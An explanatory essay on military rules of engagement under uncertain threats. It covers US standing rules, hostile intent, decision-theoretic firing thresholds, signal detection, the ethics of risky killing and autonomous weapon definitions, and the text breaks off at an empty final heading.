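# Rules of Engagement Under Unverifiable Threat and Their Automation

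## What rules of engagement permit when a threat cannot be checked

Rules of engagement are the orders that tell a military force when, where and against whom it may use force. Soldiers often cannot see what they are shooting at, which makes the rules harder to follow. Suppose a patrol is crossing a field when someone opens fire on it from a tree line about 300 metres away. Smoke covers the trees, and through a thin patch a soldier briefly sees a person move. That person may be the shooter, a second fighter, or a farmer who was working under the trees and is now trying to get out. The patrol leader has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot into the smoke or hold fire, and the patrol cannot find out in that time who is in there.

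### Where the rules come from

American rules are convenient to study because much of their text is public. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues a permanent set, called the standing rules of engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves. The current text dates from June 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a copy with the secret passages blacked out. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still treats this text as the main basis of American practice.

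Commanders then adapt the standing rules to a region, a mission and a unit. Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer quoted in Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, counted as many as nine levels of command at which this can happen. The soldier at the bottom may receive the rules on a pocket-sized card. Subordinate commanders may tighten what the Secretary has approved, but they must report the restriction up the chain of command. There are some permissions they cannot grant. If the rifleman in the trees were shooting at a local police post instead of the patrol, American troops could defend the post only if the President or the Secretary had authorised them to protect the police there.

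The law of armed conflict is separate from rules of engagement and binds a force whatever its commanders order. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) notes in its definition of the term that rules of engagement must always stay within that law. They can, however, be much stricter. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, explains that a government may put certain targets or weapons off limits for reasons such as influencing world opinion or avoiding provoking an opponent into a wider fight. For example, a commander could forbid patrols to fire into any tree line near a village, even where the law would allow the shot. A soldier who fired anyway would be disobeying an order without necessarily committing a war crime.

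Politicians can loosen this extra layer of policy without changing the legal minimum. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, attacked "stupid rules of engagement" in a speech to generals at Quantico and again at a news conference on 2 March 2026. Human Rights Watch complains that he has also weakened the posts and mechanisms that are supposed to keep American forces within the law.

### Three grounds for firing

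Under the standing rules, a soldier can have any of three grounds for shooting, each of which requires knowing something different: the target belongs to a force that the United States has declared hostile, it has committed a hostile act, or it shows hostile intent.

A declared hostile force is any military, paramilitary or civilian force, or any terrorist, that the appropriate American authority has declared hostile. (The paragraph on who holds this authority is one of those the Department of Defense blacked out.) After the declaration, troops no longer have to wait for the enemy to act, which the lawyers' handbook describes as a shift from conduct to status. A soldier may shoot a member of the force who is eating lunch, but not one who is surrendering or is out of the fight through wounds or sickness. The soldier therefore needs to know whether a person belongs to the force. A uniform can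 make this visible, but identifying fighters who dress like their neighbours may take weeks of intelligence work, and a glimpse of a figure in smoke gives almost no evidence of membership.

The other two grounds belong to self-defence. Unit commanders always keep the right to defend their units, and the standing rules make it an obligation as well. A higher commander can narrow what a unit may do to accomplish its mission but cannot take this away. (An individual soldier's self-defence is less secure, since the unit commander may limit it.)

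A hostile act is "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that it has designated for protection. The term also covers force used directly to stop American troops from doing their job. To respond, a soldier has to know that an attack has taken place and where it came from, but doesn't need to know the attacker's allegiance. Soldiers may use force against the attacker, or pursue him, only while he keeps committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent. If the shooting from the trees stops, the patrol has to judge whether the rifleman is reloading or has left.

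Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the same people and property, and it also includes a threat to obstruct the mission. This is the most elastic of the three grounds because the soldier has to predict what someone will do. Under the standing rules, anyone from a general to a private may judge whether a threat is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances known to American forces at the time. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." For operations at sea and in the air, the rules tell commanders to use their best judgment and warn that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. Lists of example indicators follow, but the Department of Defense has blacked out most of them.

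*When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) shows how broadly soldiers can interpret "hostile intent". The study covers American, French, German and British practice in Afghanistan and draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. A French commander described convoys leaving a base while a shepherd talked on his phone, apparently reporting their position. The commander called this a clear hostile act but asked, "But can you just kill the guy?" The commander would not have given the order, but thought that many of the other international forces would have fired. A former senior American commander discussed a case in which soldiers break into a house at night and a woman inside shines a light on them. That commander did not hesitate to call this hostile intent ("You bet it is"), because the light would show the soldiers to the enemy.

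Part of the disagreement is legal. Gaston points out that the law of armed conflict has no provision on a soldier's self-defence, so states fill the gap themselves. Most European countries take the right from domestic law and read it narrowly, and some of their soldiers held fire for fear of prosecution at home. The United States reads imminence more loosely. The narrow reading puts soldiers at risk, while the looser one endangers civilians. The interviews show that trained officers would have given opposite orders about the same shepherd, but interviews of this kind cannot show how common each reading was.

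American troops usually also need positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that what they are about to attack is a lawful target. The term is not among the seven defined in the unclassified part of the standing rules, and soldiers tend to meet it in the orders for a particular mission. The patrol, for instance, has plainly suffered a hostile act and has grounds to shoot at whoever did it, but it must also be reasonably certain that the figure in the smoke is that person. For hostile intent, whether there are grounds to fire and whether this is the right target are nearly the same question, since the shepherd is a target only because of what the shepherd seems about to do.

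"Reasonable certainty" has no numerical threshold, and a soldier can have it and still be wrong. An American commander told Gaston about checkpoints where a soldier mistook a speeding car for an attack and opened fire, when the driver was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. In the commander's view, the Afghans had done nothing wrong and the soldier had followed the rules. Positive identification also does not address harm to people near the target. The law of armed conflict governs what the shooter owes them and what is required when doubt about a target remains.

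### Three kinds of ignorance

"The patrol cannot verify the threat" could mean several things, and the cases so far do not distinguish between them. The patrol may not know whether there is a threat. It may know that there is one but not who poses it. Or it may know both but not who else is nearby.

One of these questions can be settled while others remain open. At the tree line, the patrol knows it is under threat because it is being shot at, but it doesn't know the source of the fire or whether a family is sheltering in the ditch behind. In the shepherd's case, everyone can see who is holding the phone, but nobody knows whether he is preparing an attack or chatting with a cousin. With a sniper at a known window of an apartment block, the only question is who else is in the building. Evidence that settles one question may not help with the others. Another burst from the trees would make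 the patrol surer that it is under attack, but no surer about the figure it saw.

The three grounds for firing address these gaps unevenly, and none of them covers bystanders. A declaration of hostility lets the soldier fire without determining whether this person is a threat right now, so the decision depends entirely on the person's identity. A hostile act establishes that a threat existed a moment ago, but not where it came from. Hostile intent requires the soldier to predict whether there is a threat at all.

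The standing rules therefore allow the patrol leader to fire at the place the shots came from. That fire may be heavier than the attack, as long as its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what a decisive response requires. Shooting at the moving figure goes further and depends on whether the leader can be reasonably certain that the shots came from that figure. Raking the whole tree line in the hope of hitting somebody goes further still and belongs with unobserved fire, where no observer can see the point of impact.

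### Why nobody can simply go and look

More information would help in all of these cases. Four things commonly stand in the way.

Time is the most obvious obstacle to checking a threat. A car doing 60 kilometres an hour covers the last 100 metres to a checkpoint in six seconds. The soldier can signal and shout, and the standing rules call for a warning when time and circumstances permit, but a driver who does not stop may be a bomber or may not have understood the warning. Hostile intent poses a deeper problem, because the only conclusive proof of an imminent attack is the attack itself. Lack of time also makes the other two questions harder to answer. A rifleman can change position after every few shots, and finding out who lives in a compound takes hours or days of watching.

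From several hundred metres, a person digging an irrigation ditch looks much like a person burying a bomb, and troops in Afghanistan shot farmers they presumed were burying bombs. In another case that Gaston reports, American soldiers in Helmand shot a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, which people use for water and petrol but insurgents also used for bombs. He had no weapon or bomb parts. An attacker can also set off a bomb by phone while standing well back from it or out of sight.

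Smoke, leaves, walls, darkness and ordinary clothes can all conceal a threat, and equipment only partly solves the problem. The American commander who would have fired on the woman with the light gave a second reason: soldiers cannot tell a man from a woman through night-vision goggles. A thermal sight can show a warm body through some kinds of smoke, but not whose side the person is on, and it may not show people behind a thick wall at all.

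Jamming, or deliberate interference with radio signals, matters most where identification depends on electronics. The standing rules list the means available for identifying an unknown aircraft: visual recognition, radio contact, comparison with flight plans, electronic interrogation (a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically) and analysis of the track. If the radio and the coded query fail, the lack of a reply does not show whether the aircraft is hostile. The Department of Defense tells commanders to consider that it may be in distress, off course, hijacked or carrying a defector. Under the rules, a pilot should fly up and look "when feasible". On the ground, a patrol might send a small drone over the smoke to see who is behind the trees. If someone jams the link, the patrol would lose the picture and know no more about the source or the bystanders than it did before.

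### The same rule in a machine

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override but that can fire without the supervisor's input.

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, gives essentially this definition. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on the particular tank a soldier picked is semi-autonomous. A weapon sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model would not be, because specifying a type of target does not count as selecting a target.

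The directive's wording is under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Tan (2026) wrote in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that there was no agreed international definition in March. By then, states negotiating under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons had provisional language. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of their expert group, describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. In all these versions,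 no person has to approve the individual shot after activation, which is the point that matters at the tree line.

Such a weapon could take the patrol's place. A gun on a mast guards the edge of the field, and the local commander switched it on this morning with an instruction to return fire at the source of any shots. Shots come from the trees. The gun's sensors detect the flashes, then the smoke, then a warm shape moving close to where the flashes were, and the gun fires. It has no more information than the patrol leader would have had, and both follow rules that other people wrote in advance. On that description, it is hard to say how the machine has increased the danger or reduced anyone's control.

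The standing rules depend heavily on a person being present. They require that person to assess all the facts known at the time, and he or she may hold fire because something looks wrong, even if the reason is on no list. The rules also acknowledge that nobody can define in advance everything that counts as hostile intent, yet anyone who builds the rule into a gun has to write down some definition. Whether building such a rule into a machine changes anything that matters is therefore an open question. The difference may be small when the person on the spot can see only smoke and has three seconds to decide. But it bears on who sets the threshold for firing, who runs the risk of a mistake and who answers for it. It also bears on whether people keep what diplomats call meaningful human control, a contested standard for how much they must understand, decide and be able to stop.

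## When the odds justify firing

The patrol leader at the tree line can treat the choice as a bet, estimating the patrol's expected losses from firing and from holding fire and picking the option with the smaller loss. This comparison shows which facts the decision depends on, but it doesn't settle whether the shot is lawful or right.

### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that the figure in the smoke is a real attacker, M the loss if an attack succeeds, and W the loss if the patrol hits a harmless person. M and W need a common unit, so for now let each death count as 1, whoever dies. Let e be the probability that firing stops a real attack, and h the probability that firing hits a harmless person when there is no attacker.

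If the patrol holds fire and nothing else stops the attack, its expected loss is pM. If it fires, a real attack still succeeds with probability 1 − e, and the shots hit a harmless person with probability h, so the expected loss is p(1 − e)M + (1 − p)hW. Firing comes out lower when peM (the attack losses it prevents) exceeds (1 − p)hW (the harm it does by mistake). Solving for p gives the firing threshold:

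p > hW / (hW + eM)

Suppose M and W are both 1 and a soldier has a fair shot at the figure, with e = 0.8 and h = 0.5. Here e is higher than h because bullets that miss can still drive a rifleman into cover. The threshold is 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38. Above that, the patrol does better on average by shooting, even though the figure may well be harmless.

If the patrol fires blindly into the smoke, e and h might both drop to 0.2. The threshold then rises only to 0.5, because blind fire is less likely to hit farmers as well as less likely to stop attackers. But at p = 0.6, blind fire lowers the expected loss by only 0.04, compared with 0.28 for the fair shot. Almost any additional loss can cancel so small a gain, for example if the shots give away the patrol's position. An additional loss of 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.38 to 0.42 for the fair shot, and from 0.5 to about 0.63 for blind fire.

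The decision depends on p, the probability that this figure is the shooter. Knowing that someone is shooting at the patrol does not push p close to 1. If the figure is a farmer, the real rifleman keeps shooting from somewhere else whether or not the patrol fires at the farmer, so the loss he causes is the same whether the patrol fires or holds fire, and it cancels out of the comparison.

Civilians beside a real attacker change the formula. Let k be the number of them the patrol can expect to hit when it fires at a real attacker. The benefit of firing at an attacker then falls from eM to eM − kW, and the threshold becomes hW / (hW + eM − kW). With k = 0.3 and the fair shot, the threshold rises from 0.38 to 0.5. If kW is at least as large as eM, firing does no net good even against a confirmed attacker. If the bystanders are also there when the figure is harmless, as when a family is sheltering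 in the ditch, mistaken fire endangers them too, and the threshold rises to about 0.62.

| Case | Firing threshold |
|---|---|
| Fair shot (e = 0.8, h = 0.5), M = W = 1 | 0.38 |
| Blind fire (e = h = 0.2), M = W = 1 | 0.50 |
| Fair shot, civilians only beside a real attacker (k = 0.3) | 0.50 |
| Fair shot, civilians there either way (k = 0.3) | 0.62 |
| Fair shot, hitting a harmless person counts five times as much | 0.76 |
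| Fair shot, the attack would kill ten | 0.06 |

The last two rows show how much depends on M and W, which no sensor measures.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 1 in 50 movements at the edge of the field is hostile, and that a sensor raises an alarm for 90% of hostile movements and 5% of harmless ones. Only about 27% of its alarms would then be for hostile movements, though many people would take an alarm as near proof of an attacker.

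Out of 1,000 movements, 20 are hostile, and the sensor catches 18 of them. The other 980 are harmless, but 5% of them, or 49, also set off an alarm. So 18 of the 67 alarms are real, and the probability of an attacker after one alarm is about 27%, below the 38% threshold. On a front line where half of all movements are hostile, an alarm from the same sensor would be right about 95% of the time. An opponent who learns how the sensor works can change these rates on purpose.

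A second sensor with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It confirms about 16 of the 18 real alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones, which raises the probability to about 87%. But if both sensors read heat and the false alarms come from rocks heated by the sun, the second sensor repeats the first one's errors and the probability stays at 27%. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, warn that in medicine and other fields, counting the same information twice artificially doubles its weight. Partial overlap is probably more common. If the second sensor confirms half of the first one's false alarms, the probability after two alarms is only about 40%, barely enough to fire.

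### Telling threats apart and being willing to fire

The sensor's 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate depend on where its designers set the detection threshold. A lower threshold would catch more attackers but raise more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates the threshold from the sensor's ability to tell attackers from farmers.

The theory comes from electronics, where Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how someone watching a fluctuating voltage should decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. Swets and colleagues apply the answer to many yes-or-no questions, including "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" They illustrate it with eye pressure, which in their example runs from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor has to pick a cut-off.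 Raising it means fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better evidence, which makes the two ranges overlap less, can reduce both errors at once. Scurich (2022) likewise points out that an algorithm scoring airline passengers as dangerous or harmless will give the two groups overlapping scores, however accurate it is.

Breast cancer screening shows how moving the cut-off can increase false alarms. In an example from Swets and colleagues, doctors who act when the probability of cancer reaches 5% find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they act at 2% instead, they find 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women. The lower cut-off doesn't make them any better at reading the images. Likewise, a commander who orders troops to be more careful or more aggressive moves the cut-off without changing how well they can identify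 threats.

Better evidence doesn't automatically reduce the kind of mistake one cares about. Swets and colleagues describe general radiologists who used a statistical aid to read mammograms. The aid let them find 80 cancers in 100 instead of 67 with as many false alarms as before, or still find 67 and cut false alarms from 20 in 100 to 8. An army with a better thermal sight has the same choice. It can shoot fewer farmers, or fire more readily and catch more attackers while shooting as many farmers as before.

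The best cut-off follows from the same quantities as the firing threshold. Swets and colleagues give a formula, which they credit to Peterson and colleagues, based on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the threat is real than if it isn't. The observer should say yes when this ratio exceeds the odds against a threat multiplied by the relative harm of the two errors. In the field, the odds against are 49 to 1 and the relative harm for the fair shot is 0.5/0.8, so the evidence has to be about 31 times likelier if the person is an attacker than if they aren't. One alarm has a ratio of 90/5, or 18, which isn't enough. Two independent alarms are enough, because their ratios multiply to 324.

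The closest well-measured comparison to judging hostile intent may be predicting violence by psychiatric patients, where accuracy has been modest. Swets and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians did slightly better than chance with male patients and no better than chance with female ones. Statistical rules did better. Researchers backed by the MacArthur Foundation coded 134 risk factors for more than 900 patients leaving hospital. Over the next 20 weeks, 44% of the patients their rule classed as high-risk committed a violent act, against 4% of the low-risk ones. So even with files and interviews, most of the high-risk patients did nothing violent in that period. A raised rifle is much stronger evidence of intent than anything in a hospital file, but a shepherd holding a phone may not be.

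### When a second look is worth the danger

So far the patrol leader has had to fire or hold fire at once, but a leader can often also wait a few seconds and look again. Doctors face the same choice when they can withhold treatment, order a test or treat straight away. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor should do nothing, above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing, and a test is worth its risk only in between.

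The same calculation applies to the patrol. Suppose the second look has the sensor's error rates, and the patrol fires only if that look shows a threat. Let d be the chance that a real attacker strikes during the delay. Waiting spares most of the harmless people the patrol would otherwise shoot at, an expected gain of (1 − p) × 0.95 × hW. But the patrol loses its chance to stop a real attacker who strikes first or whom the second look misses, an expected loss of p × eM × [1 − 0.9(1 − d)]. For the fair shot at p = 0.6, waiting is better than firing at once if d is below about a third.

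With d at 10%, the second look is worth taking whenever p lies between about 4% and 76%. With d at 50%, a real attacker has an even chance of striking first during the delay, yet the range is still about 6% to 52%. It stays this wide because the second look, with a false alarm rate of 5%, clears 95% of the innocent. Above the upper limit, waiting can be useless even when it is perfectly safe. At p = 0.9, a clear second look would lower the probability only to about 49%, which is still above the firing threshold, so the leader would shoot either way.

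The patrol need not fix the number of looks in advance. It can keep a running total of the evidence and stop as soon as the total is strong enough in either direction. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. Swets and Birdsall, in *Deferred decision in human signal detection* (1967), put the saving at about half, compared with a fixed number of looks. They also tested whether people can do this by having six male high-school students listen for a faint tone in noise. The students lost one point for each extra listen, gained 30 for a right answer and lost 30 for a wrong one. They were fairly good at knowing when to stop, though they showed a consistent bias, and some common training methods made them combine the evidence less efficiently. Unlike a patrol, they were in no danger and were playing for about a dollar a session.

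If the number of looks is limited, the best policy is to keep the standard of evidence roughly constant until the limit is close and then relax it quickly. On the last look, even slight evidence is enough to settle the decision. A car approaching a checkpoint limits the number of looks in this way, so a soldier who fires on weak evidence in the last second might be following the best available policy.

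A warning is a second look that also changes what people do. Suppose that 1 car in 50 carries a bomb and the soldiers signal every car to stop. If 80% of harmless drivers and 5% of bombers obey, then out of 1,000 cars, the warning clears 784 harmless drivers, while 196 harmless drivers and 19 bombers keep coming. A driver who ignores the signal is therefore still harmless about 91% of the time. He may not have seen it, or he may be hurrying to hospital like the driver in Gaston's checkpoint case. Soldiers who give a warning can also lose the advantage of surprise or prompt a bomber to detonate early, and both risks belong in the calculation as part of the danger of delay.

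### Shooting people who are probably harmless

If the bomb would kill ten people, the table's threshold for firing is about 6%. The driver who ignores the signal has a 9% chance of being a bomber, so the formula favours shooting a person who is very probably innocent.

In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) regards results like this as refuting what he calls the Balancing Approach, in which the certainty a soldier needs rises and falls with the military and humanitarian stakes. He objects that this approach treats killing someone as no worse than letting someone die, and ignores the difference between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. He proposes that, whatever the stakes, a soldier may not intentionally kill a person whom he believes to be a civilian, or whom he does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. The consequences of error can raise the required certainty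 above this minimum, with extra weight against killing. A soldier who cannot reach the required level must hold fire.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a floor but applies it to the evidence instead of the soldier's beliefs, so the evidence must make it more likely than not that the target is a combatant. The article also rejects the extra weight that Haque puts on killing above the floor as double-counting. It argues that even if this weight were legitimate, it should matter little when soldiers have special duties to protect one another.

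A floor of 50% protects the driver at the checkpoint however big the bomb is, but it also rules out the shot at the tree line when the probability is between 0.38 and 0.5, where firing would be fair. For each car that ignores the signal, holding fire gives up about 0.7 expected lives saved to avoid about 0.46 expected wrongful deaths. Anyone who defends the floor has to argue that the two kinds of death do not count equally, as Haque believes.

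In *Duty and Doubt*, the philosopher Seth Lazar agrees that people have rights which limit trade-offs, but he distrusts probability cut-offs. His example is a firefighter who may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%. The firefighter could divide "the weather turns bad" into narrower possibilities, each below 1%, and ignore them all. A soldier could do the same to the ditch behind the trees by considering it one metre at a time. This seems a weaker objection to Haque's floor, since "this person is a combatant" is hard to divide in the same way. In *In dubious battle*, Lazar (2018) also rejects the criminal-trial standard of requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt before killing, and argues for putting rights into decision theory instead.

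In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the building had been checked and the chance that anyone was there was 1%. In another, Allie had heard a voice that was probably a person's, and the chance was 80%. Most philosophers would say that Allie is more to blame in the second version but that the killing itself is equally bad in both. Lazar thinks the killing is also worse in the second, because Allie showed more disrespect for Bruce's life and left his survival more to luck. Lazar (2015) had already applied this idea to war, arguing that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was that he was innocent.

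If so, W grows as p falls. Suppose, for illustration, that killing someone who is almost certainly innocent counts three times as much as killing someone who almost certainly isn't, and that the weight changes linearly in between. The threshold for the fair shot then rises from 0.38 to about 0.54, with no special cut-off at 50%. For the bomb that would kill ten, it rises from 0.06 to about 0.15, which is enough to protect the driver. But if the bomb would kill twenty, the threshold is about 0.08 and the driver is again a target. *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians* (Benbaji 2017) argues that Lazar's account fails to give civilians robust protection, and this is at least one way it could fail. A steeper increase in W would protect the driver even when the bomb is somewhat bigger, but a big enough bomb would always make the driver a target.

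There is a further difficulty with putting everything on one scale. *Duty and Doubt* makes it with runaway trolleys. I may divert a trolley that is about to kill ten people onto a track where it kills two. I may save my own son from a trolley instead of saving ten strangers from another. But I may not save my son by diverting a trolley onto two people. If one scale measured all of this, saving the son would outrank saving the ten, saving the ten would outrank not killing the two, and so I should be allowed to kill the two for my son. Lazar concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength, since some can justify an act without requiring it. A soldier's loyalty to a friend in the patrol may work like this. It could justify rescuing the friend before a larger number of strangers without justifying fire at two people who are probably farmers. The formula, with a single M and a single W, has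 no room for the distinction. (How much risk the soldiers themselves must accept is a separate part of the dispute.)

Lazar also gives a practical reason to work out such a theory. Engineers already build machines on probability and decision theory, and he argues that without an alternative "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists". Such agents would do whatever has the best expected outcome and would not recognise rights as limits on what they may do.

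### When nobody knows p

The worked examples assume that 1 movement in 50 is hostile, but a real patrol would rarely know the true figure. If it could be anywhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20, the probability that a movement is hostile after one alarm is between 8% and 49%, a range that includes the 38% threshold. After two independent alarms, the probability is between 62% and 95%, so it exceeds the threshold even at the low end. The patrol can therefore sometimes decide without a good estimate of how common hostile movements are, provided the evidence is strong and really independent.

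Error rates are uncertain too. Swets and colleagues note that a rule built on one population may fail on another; one well-known guide to predicting violence drew on male offenders who were mostly white Canadians. They also warn against grading a test with its own results. If doctors use a scan to help decide who is ill and then check the scan against that diagnosis, it will look more accurate than it is. An army that records everyone it shoots as an enemy makes the same mistake, and its false alarm rate will look lower than it is.

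The answer also depends on whether the probability that counts is the leader's own estimate, the one the available evidence supports, or the one that better enquiries would have produced. Lazar leans towards the last, although he admits that it is hard to say how much enquiry morality demands without circular reasoning. On that view, a patrol leader who left a working drone in the truck could not defend the shot by saying that no one could see much.

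### When the losses are hard to compare

Lazar argues that people can't consistently refuse to compare a soldier's death with a farmer's. If two considerations are truly incomparable, then so are a certainty of one and a tiny chance of the other. Since almost every choice carries some tiny chance of killing an innocent person, nobody could rationally choose anything. That seems right, but it shows only that M and W must be roughly comparable and doesn't establish their ratio.

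The ratio people are committed to can be worked out from the certainty they demand. With the fair shot, a commander who wants 90% certainty is treating one harmless person's death as about as bad as 14 deaths from an attack. At 99% the figure is about 158. The commander may reject both numbers, and may say that the rule protects a right and was never meant to set a rate of exchange between deaths.

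Averages also leave out how losses are spread. In another of Lazar's examples, a villain offers a choice between a coin toss that kills either two people or nobody and a die roll that is certain to kill exactly one. The expected number of deaths is the same, but someone who fears the worst case will choose the die. Lazar suspects that people should be more cautious in this sense when the worst case is very bad, though he leaves the matter open. At the checkpoint, where the worst case is the bomb, such caution would favour shooting.

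A rough estimate of the ratio can be enough to decide whether to fire. Suppose people agree only that W is between one and ten times M. The threshold for the fair shot is then between 38% and 86%. One alarm from the sensor gives a probability of 27%, which is below that whole range, and two independent alarms give 87%, which is just above it. At 60%, firing has the lower expected loss only if W is less than 2.4 times M.

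## How an opponent responds to a known firing rule

The worked examples so far assumed that 1 movement in 50 at the edge of the field is hostile, whatever the patrol does. This is reasonable for sun-heated rocks, which give off the same heat under any rules of engagement, but fighters and farmers change how they move, dress and drive once they have some idea of what draws fire. The probability p of a real threat therefore depends partly on the rule itself.

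### Firing first out of fear

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would prefer to leave quietly, and the householder would prefer to let him. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to shoot only because he has the same fear. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), an earlier version of Schelling's analysis, examines whether such fears can reinforce each other when both people calculate rationally.

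His payoffs describe two sides that both want peace:

| | B holds fire | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.5, B gets 0.5 |
| A attacks | A gets 0.5, B gets −0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Neither side gains by attacking an opponent who holds fire, since that is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 1. Let P be the probability that B attacks anyway, through panic, error or a hidden wish to. Holding fire is then worth (1 − P) − 0.5P to A, or 1 − 1.5P, while attacking is worth 0.5(1 − P). The two are equal at P = 0.5, so A does better to attack if it thinks an attack by B is more likely than not. Schelling's general threshold is 1 − h, where h is the amount the attacker gains and the victim loses in a successful surprise attack. If h were 0.9, A would do better to attack once it put P at just over 10%.

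In this version of the game, the suspicions don't escalate. If both probabilities are below the limit and both sides know it, both hold fire, and the only attacks are the ones that would have happened anyway. If B's probability is 80%, A attacks in self-defence, and B, expecting this, attacks too.

A's fear is a reason to attack only because surprise gives the attacker an advantage. Suppose B's probability is 60% and A cannot surprise B. Attacking is then worth nothing to A, while holding fire is still worth 0.1, so A holds fire and both sides are better off. Schelling concludes that a nervous side may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise its opponent, or even by paying for the opponent's warning system.

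The snowball effect returns when each side relies on imperfect warnings. A side that fears attack lowers its detection threshold and so has more false alarms. If A fires on a false alarm, B comes under real attack, so B has a reason to lower its threshold too. Suppose each side's chance of firing wrongly is 5% plus half of the other side's chance. Both then settle at 10%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, they settle at 50%, where restraint in the table breaks down. A side may instead raise its threshold, because an opponent with a sensitive warning system is harder to surprise and therefore more dangerous to attack by mistake. Schelling gives the small-scale example of two armed watchmen in the same dark building, who would both be safer if they could agree to be a little slower to shoot.

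*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) derives a spiral from each government's uncertainty about what the other wants, without any faulty sensors. Two governments decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons, and each knows only its own cost of doing so. Suppose that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, that staying unarmed while the other arms brings a loss of 12, and that arming alone brings a gain of 0.1. Only the 1% of governments with costs below 0.1 will arm regardless of what the other does. But given that 1% risk, any government with a cost below about 0.22 also prefers to arm, which raises the share to 2.2%. The higher risk leads more governments to arm, raising the share to 3.6%, then 5.3%, and so on until every government arms.

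The spiral continues until every government arms if F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost of arming c, where F(c) is the share of governments with costs no higher than c, and d is the loss from staying unarmed while the other arms. It can stop sooner if eager governments are rare enough compared with reluctant ones. Baliga and Sjöström warn that their results about talking do not carry over to the outbreak of war when the advantage of striking first is large. That advantage may well be large for two riflemen at close range.

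### Looking like a farmer

If soldiers may fire only at people with visible weapons, fighters have a good reason to hide theirs. People with no visible weapon then become more dangerous on average than they were before anyone knew the rule. Similarly, a 90% detection rate measured on fighters who had never heard of the sensor doesn't reliably predict the rate for fighters who have. A strict rule still helps the soldiers, because a fighter who hides his rifle in a blanket needs time to unwrap it.

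A loose rule moves the danger to civilians. If soldiers may shoot anyone who digs near a road or carries a yellow jerry can, farmers who need ditches and water must risk being shot. The rule also weakens civilians' reason to cooperate. A driver who can cut the risk of getting shot from 10% to 1% by stopping has a strong reason to stop. If soldiers fire so readily that stopping only cuts the risk to 8%, the driver may do better to turn round and speed away, which looks like guilt to the soldiers.

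Any fixed policy towards people who look harmless can be a mistake. Suppose fighters can dress as farmers and walk up to a guard post, where a search would always catch them. If the guards never search anyone, all the fighters come. If they search everyone, no fighter comes, but the guards are then exposed all day while searching farmers, so they are tempted to stop. The stable outcome is a mixed strategy, in which each side leaves its choice partly to chance. If a successful attack is worth 1 to a fighter and capture is worth −4, searching one visitor in five at random makes his average gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so he has no reason to come.

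If the guards searched any less often, fighters would return. Fighters therefore come just often enough to make a search barely worth the trouble. If the burden of each search on the guards is equivalent to 0.02 deaths and catching a fighter prevents one death, a search reaches that point when 1 visitor in 50 is a fighter. So the 1 in 50 from the earlier examples could be a result of the guards' policy. Harsher treatment of captured fighters would let the guards search fewer people, but it wouldn't change the proportion of visitors who are fighters.

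If the guards could only fire or hold fire, and there were enough fighters, the share of fighters among visitors would rise to the firing threshold of 38%. The guards would then have to fire at random on some visitors, even though 62% of visitors would be farmers. Haque's minimum standard of certainty forbids this.

Computer security has a version of the same problem. In *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), a spy chooses how many times to hit a target and a defender chooses how many hits to treat as proof. A spy who knows that five hits trigger detection can safely make four, but a defender who expects four will lower the threshold to four. The analysis therefore looks for an equilibrium in which both sides randomise.

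### Warnings that separate attackers from others

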